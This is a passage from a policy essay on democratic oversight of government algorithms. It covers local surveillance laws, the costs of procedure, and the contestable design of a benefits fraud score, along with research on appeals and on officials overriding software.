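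In *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Crump (2021) therefore proposed that Congress attach conditions to the money. Local elected representatives would have to approve each technology through a public process. Each technology would also need a written policy on when the police may use it, what happens to the data, and how to tell whether it works. She argues that local officials are best placed to decide because crime rates and trust in the police vary between cities.

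Some cities did this without Congress. A review cited in her proposal counted 14 places with surveillance laws by September 2020. Seattle's council passed its current law unanimously after eight months of public involvement, according to Avvo's *Seattle keeps city surveillance in check* (2018). The city's departments must consult the community before asking the council to approve a purchase.

Unlike purchasing rules, these laws can cover systems that a city gets for free. Berkeley, California, requires its council to approve any surveillance tool, so a free or donated one should not escape review in the way Johnson and colleagues found some AI does. But the staff who fill in the forms have to recognise what they are acquiring. In *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), Meg Young, Michael Katell and Peaks Krafft found notable cases in which city employees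 did not realise that a technology covered by the law relied on algorithms or machine learning.

The laws have not stopped cities from buying surveillance equipment. NationGraph's *Berkeley Seeks Vendors for Drones, License Plate Readers, and Surveillance Cameras* describes a broad package that the city sought years after passing its law. Crump wants elected officials to decide knowingly, and they may decide that they want the cameras, so such purchases don't necessarily mean the laws have failed.

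Voters may also choose less procedure. In March 2024 San Franciscans approved a measure that lets the police use some new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy for approval. San Diego's council narrowed its law the same year, after officials complained that it covered hundreds of tools, many of them routine. A city could avoid much of that burden by putting low-risk tools on a published list and holding full hearings only for technology that identifies or tracks people.

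### When procedure gets in the way

Supporters of public procedure tend to focus on the harm bad software does and overlook the harm caused by delay. Each month of delay in correcting the illegal rules in Colorado's benefits program left people without help for another month. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), law professor Nicholas Bagley argues that procedural requirements often make government less effective without making it more legitimate, and that they give well-funded industries more chances to block rules they dislike.

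Procedure can discourage officials from consulting the public. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people usually needs the budget office's approval, which can take six months or longer. There are exceptions, including some kinds of user testing, but a cautious official may still find it easier not to ask people whether they understand a form.

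Mulligan and Bamberger's test helps by reserving the heavier procedure for choices that set policy. An agency that finds its program contradicts the law should correct the program at once and explain the change afterwards. For a new threshold, it could publish a temporary setting with an end date and collect comments while people see how it works. A temporary setting would be risky for a program that can cut off someone's rent money, but reasonable for one that only sends a letter.

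Cohen and colleagues list "accountability overload" among the reasons the government gets poor digital tools, so they do not think more oversight is always better. They also blame the federal preference for buying from private companies, which the law has encouraged since 1979. Budget office guidance lets agencies develop their own products only for "inherently governmental" work. This restriction makes sense for office furniture such as desks, but it can leave an agency dependent on a vendor for software used to determine people's benefits.

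Proposed reforms would make it easier for agencies to build their own software and would train more people to do it. Agencies would consult the people affected before choosing a solution, keep checking the system throughout its use, and revise the specifications as they learn. Under the usual approach, an agency writes all its requirements at the start, and outdated ones carry over from stage to stage. The public would see the system while staff could still change it cheaply, so consultation would not have to slow development.

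Bamberger signed the paper in support, and its proposals fit the four rules well. But Cohen and colleagues leave aside how their plan would affect costs and how it would fare under current law. The plan also needs the kind of in-house engineers that the government lost when it closed 18F.

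## Building systems that people can question

An agency can take public comments on the cutoff its fraud program uses to flag cases, publish its reasons for choosing it, and still give caseworkers a screen that shows only a red flag. After a few years, hardly anyone on the staff may remember that somebody chose the cutoff. Mulligan and Bamberger's *Procurement as Policy* therefore also recommends contestable design, which exposes a system's value-laden features and lets people question and change them while they use it.

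Mulligan and Bamberger set three goals for the design of systems that people can question. One is to expose the values built into a system. For example, HunchLab, a program that told police where to patrol, let each community decide how much more important it was to prevent a murder than a burglary. Mulligan and Bamberger would treat the threshold in Amazon's face-matching software similarly. The software would display it prominently, and staff would choose it themselves during setup instead of inheriting a default.

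The design should also keep people thinking. Mulligan and Bamberger cite research on radiologists who used software to read mammograms. The radiologists looked hard at films the software marked as suspicious and caught many of its false alarms. They rarely looked as closely at films it marked as normal, so they missed nearly all the cancers the software missed. Catching the false alarms had helped convince them that it seldom overlooked anything. Periodically handing the task back to a person and showing how confident the system is in each result have both worked as remedies in other settings.

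Finally, the design should leave room for argument about social and political values. Fairness has several competing definitions, so Mulligan and Bamberger would put the choice between them at "the least fixed point of technical intervention", where people can most easily change it later.

In this account, agency staff do most of the questioning. Kars Alfrink and colleagues go further in *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), calling for systems that respond to human intervention throughout their life. They would also give tools to the people a decision affects and to third parties acting for them.

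### Explanations, appeals and published code

Suppose, as in the earlier example, an agency delays a woman's benefits because its program flagged her for moving house twice in a year. The agency could publish the program's code, but she probably couldn't read it, and even if she could, nobody would have to answer her questions. Canada's government published a register of its AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono et al., 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that the register described the technology but left out much of the human judgment involved in using it. The paper calls the result "visibility without contestability".

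With an explanation, the woman would learn why the program flagged her, but she couldn't dispute whether moving should count. An appeal might get her money released, but appeals normally take place outside the software and don't change its settings, so the next person who moved twice would have the same trouble. If an agency flags 4,950 honest people and 5 percent of them appeal and win, about 250 people get their money sooner, but the agency can still expect to flag about 4,950 honest people the next year.

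Computer scientists also study recourse, which means telling someone what to change, such as staying in one flat for a year, to get a better result. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that a person seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct, while a person contesting it thinks it is wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much contestability should cover. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) limits it to giving people information they can use to demand that a decision about them be revoked, partly because justifying a model for a whole population may take different information from disputing a single result. That is true, but an agency can supply both kinds.

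### Designing for tussle

Network engineers had a similar idea in 2002. In *Tussle in Cyberspace*, Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues used the word "tussle" for the continuing struggle between internet users, companies and governments with conflicting interests. They argued that engineers could not settle this struggle in advance, so they should build systems that allow outcomes to differ from place to place and let people contest those outcomes within the design instead of having to break it.

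Clark and colleagues advised engineers to separate functions that people will fight over from those they won't. Domain names do this badly, because they locate computers but also work as trademarks. A quarrel over a brand can therefore disrupt the way people find a machine. Email dealt with such conflicts fairly well, because users could choose which servers handled their messages. Clark and colleagues did not think their advice made a design neutral, since engineers still decide which choices people get.

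For a fraud program, people can make these choices at three stages:

- Design time, when developers decide what the program predicts and which records it learns from.
- Configuration time, when an agency sets it up and picks a cutoff.
- Run time, when a caseworker uses it on a particular claim.

Postponing a choice makes it easier to revise, but also passes it to someone else. If developers set the cutoff, the vendor controls it, but if each caseworker sets one, the outcome of a claim will depend on who opens the file, just as the outcomes of disability cases in the United States have depended on which judge hears them. An official who answers for the cutoff should therefore set it when the system is configured, and caseworkers should be free to make exceptions.

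### A fraud score that people can challenge

A contestable version of the program could have four screens.

The settings screen has no default cutoff. As an official moves a slider to set one, she sees how many frauds the program would probably catch and how many honest claimants it would flag. She can also see whether the mistakes fall mostly on one group. Before saving, she must enter her name, her reasons and a date for reviewing the setting.

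A caseworker who opens a flagged claim sees the score, how uncertain it is, the facts that raised it, and the cutoff. A score of 71 against a cutoff of 70 means little if it could easily be off by five points. Releasing the payment takes no more clicks than holding it, and she records a reason either way. The program also gives her some unflagged claims without showing her their scores. This keeps her from checking only the claims the software flags, and helps the agency estimate how much fraud it misses.

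The claimant's page begins with the rule she may have broken and the evidence. It then gives the facts the program used, a way to correct them, and the telephone number of someone who can release her money. She can dispute the hold on her payment or the setting behind it, such as the cutoff or the use of house moves as a factor. Advice groups can also dispute a setting, even if none of their clients has a payment on hold.

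The last screen is a public page showing who set the cutoff, when and why, and how the actual errors compare with the forecast. It also lists challenges to the setting and the agency's answers, without naming claimants. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a similar register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting changes to the rules, along with a duty to respond to substantial points. Without that duty, the agency could collect objections through the button for disputing a setting and never answer them. The agency could also promise to reconsider the cutoff if it flags, say, a fifth more honest people than forecast.

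### What people say they would challenge

Amsterdam once planned to use a risk score to decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) used this case to interview 21 people who had rented out their homes, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each read an invented letter accusing them of an illegal rental and warning of a penalty of up to €21,750, and then saw an information sheet listing how much each fact had added to the score, including 3.87 for the street code.

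All of them wanted to know why the city had flagged them, and the list of numbers did not satisfy them. One asked the city to name what he or she had actually done wrong. People who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the model worked because they could not see how to use that information. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to question the model and its development. Most put their own case first and thought challenging the system would be more feasible as a group.

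This supports putting the rule and the evidence at the top of the claimant's page, and letting organisations challenge the settings. The interviews are weaker evidence of what people would do if they faced a real penalty. The city had not put the system into use, and the researchers recruited some participants through personal contacts and posters at their own institution.

In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts about regulating public-sector AI, using a French score for detecting welfare fraud as an example. The paper distinguishes explanations from justifications, and individual challenges from collective ones.

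Research on real disputes suggests that people need more than a button to contest a decision. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) examines how people pursued claims to land in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. A summary from Harvard CRCS reports that contesting a decision was costly and that applicants might not succeed without help. Some rules prevented disputes from arising. American housing applicants, for instance, had the right to explain their circumstances before they could be refused over a criminal record.

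There is little field evidence that people use features for challenging a system's settings. Even ordinary appeals can be rare. KFF, a health research group, found that in 2023 patients and doctors appealed fewer than one in eight refusals by the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans for older Americans, although more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. An agency that waits for claimants to report its mistakes will probably miss most of them.

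City council members successfully challenged Amsterdam's welfare score through politics. According to openresearch.amsterdam, they questioned the project in a special technical session after the pilot, then agreed to end it.

### Whether officials overrule the software

Contestable design also depends on officials who are willing to disagree with a score. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Several studies in the review found that officials often overrode recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises other research in which people deferred to software even when they had the information to see that it was wrong.

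Whether officials disagree with an algorithm in the right cases matters more than how often they disagree. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers at a child-abuse hotline were less likely to follow the algorithm's scores when a technical fault had made them wrong. But overrides can also bring back human bias. *Man and machine* describes research on sentencing in which race helped predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences.

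The best field evidence comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in an American county where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could look at a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child going into foster care, and they looked at it in at least 73 percent of those decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children in these families than in the control group, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups.

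Notes from the workers' meetings suggest that the score drew their attention to things it did not measure, such as a recent change in the family. They did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the software would have done alone. However, the trial tested officials' freedom to disagree with a score, not their power to change how the software worked. The teams also had about five members who discussed each case and had information the software lacked, advantages that a caseworker reviewing flagged claims alone does not have.

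### Defaults, rights and cheating

Configurable software can give a lot of power to whoever chooses the defaults, because many people never change them. Leaving the cutoff blank forces a choice, but a busy official may copy the number in the vendor's manual. The vendor also decides which settings users can change. A police force using HunchLab could change the weight given to burglary, but adjusting weights could not settle whether it should use predictions to send out patrols. An agency can deal with part of this problem by listing in its contract the settings it wants to control.

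Some protections, such as the notice that tells claimants why their money has stopped, should not be adjustable. People disagree about what fairness requires, but a legislature can set a minimum and leave protections beyond it configurable. Adding an option can also be harmful. If a phone maker built in police access but left it disabled, a thief or a foreign government might still be able to activate it.

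Visible settings can also help people cheat, an objection that came up in Schmude and colleagues' interviews. If shopkeepers learn that whole-dollar sales look suspicious, a dishonest one can charge $49.87 instead of $50. An honest halal grocer might do the same to avoid a false accusation, and the software could not tell the two apart. The agency could show the exact weights only to independent reviewers and tell an accused shopkeeper which sales it is asking about. It has much less reason to hide its error rates, since knowing how many honest people a program flags hardly helps anyone cheat.

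Interviewees also feared that agencies would be overwhelmed by requests. If all 4,950 honest people flagged at the lower cutoff in the earlier example challenged the result, and each challenge took an hour, the agency would need about three full-time employees to answer them. At the higher cutoff, one would be enough. Those salaries are a real expense, but when few people challenge the result, honest claimants bear the burden instead by waiting for their money. If the agency had to pay staff to answer challenges, it would have a reason to consider those delays when choosing the cutoff.
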